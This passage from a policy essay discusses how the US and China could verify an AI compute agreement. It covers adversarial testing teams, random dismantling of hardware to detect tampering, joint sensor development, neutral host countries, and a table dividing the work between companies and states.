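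Laboratories would have less influence over what gets measured if governments wrote the performance requirements and paid the teams that try to defeat the equipment. Amodo describes such a government-funded team for Lucid's pilot. This arrangement works well against a company that wants its own device to pass, but less well between rival states, because an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it later. The United States and China would each need a team, and independent researchers should also be able to attack the equipment.

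Open designs would let Chinese engineers inspect a device that an American company had paid for, but a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check, each side could pick finished devices at random and take them apart. If someone had altered 20 of 100 devices, dismantling ten would have about a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one. With only one altered device, the chance would be 10 percent. Random checks would therefore protect well against widespread tampering, but poorly if a data centre relied on a single device.

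Developing the equipment jointly would probably increase Chinese trust more than anything else, because Chinese engineers would help decide what it could record. The Joint Verification Experiment showed that rivals can work together even at secret sites. Simple power sensors would be a good place to start, since they don't need advanced chips. Secure chips would be much harder to develop together, partly because of American export controls and partly because each side would worry about teaching the other how to attack its hardware.

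The Lowy Institute suggests third countries as inspectors, and they could also host a neutral data centre or test laboratory. But a host may depend on one of the great powers for its security or its chips. The United States and China would both have to agree on the host and keep their own people at the site. A neutral host also can't replace visits to data centres in those two countries.

### What only states can do

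Private money can't give anyone the legal right to enter a Chinese data centre, and a company can't commit its government to a treaty. The table shows which work falls to companies and which to states.

| Part of the work | What companies can supply | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | money, engineers, knowledge of how laboratories train models | permission to share controlled technology |
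| Tests | servers, trial data centres, prizes | knowledge of how foreign intelligence services cheat |
| Known data centres | voluntary access | a legal right to inspect |
| Hidden data centres | records of chip sales and rentals | satellites, intercepted messages, search powers |
| Violations | evidence | fines, sanctions and other penalties |

Voluntary access is useful for trying out methods, but a company can withdraw it. Anthropic could remove its evaluators during a dispute, which is when outsiders would most want them there. A treaty would need national laws that stop companies from removing inspectors. Companies may also need permission to let foreign inspectors in, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export under American rules.

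Companies are weakest at finding secret government projects. Chip sellers and cloud providers could help by opening their records, which might show that chips were missing. But they can't search a military base, and a company that depends on government contracts might not report its own government. OpenAI's plan lists access to classified intelligence among the abilities that no private company can replicate. Even if American companies paid for excellent instruments, they could still learn nothing about an undeclared site in China.
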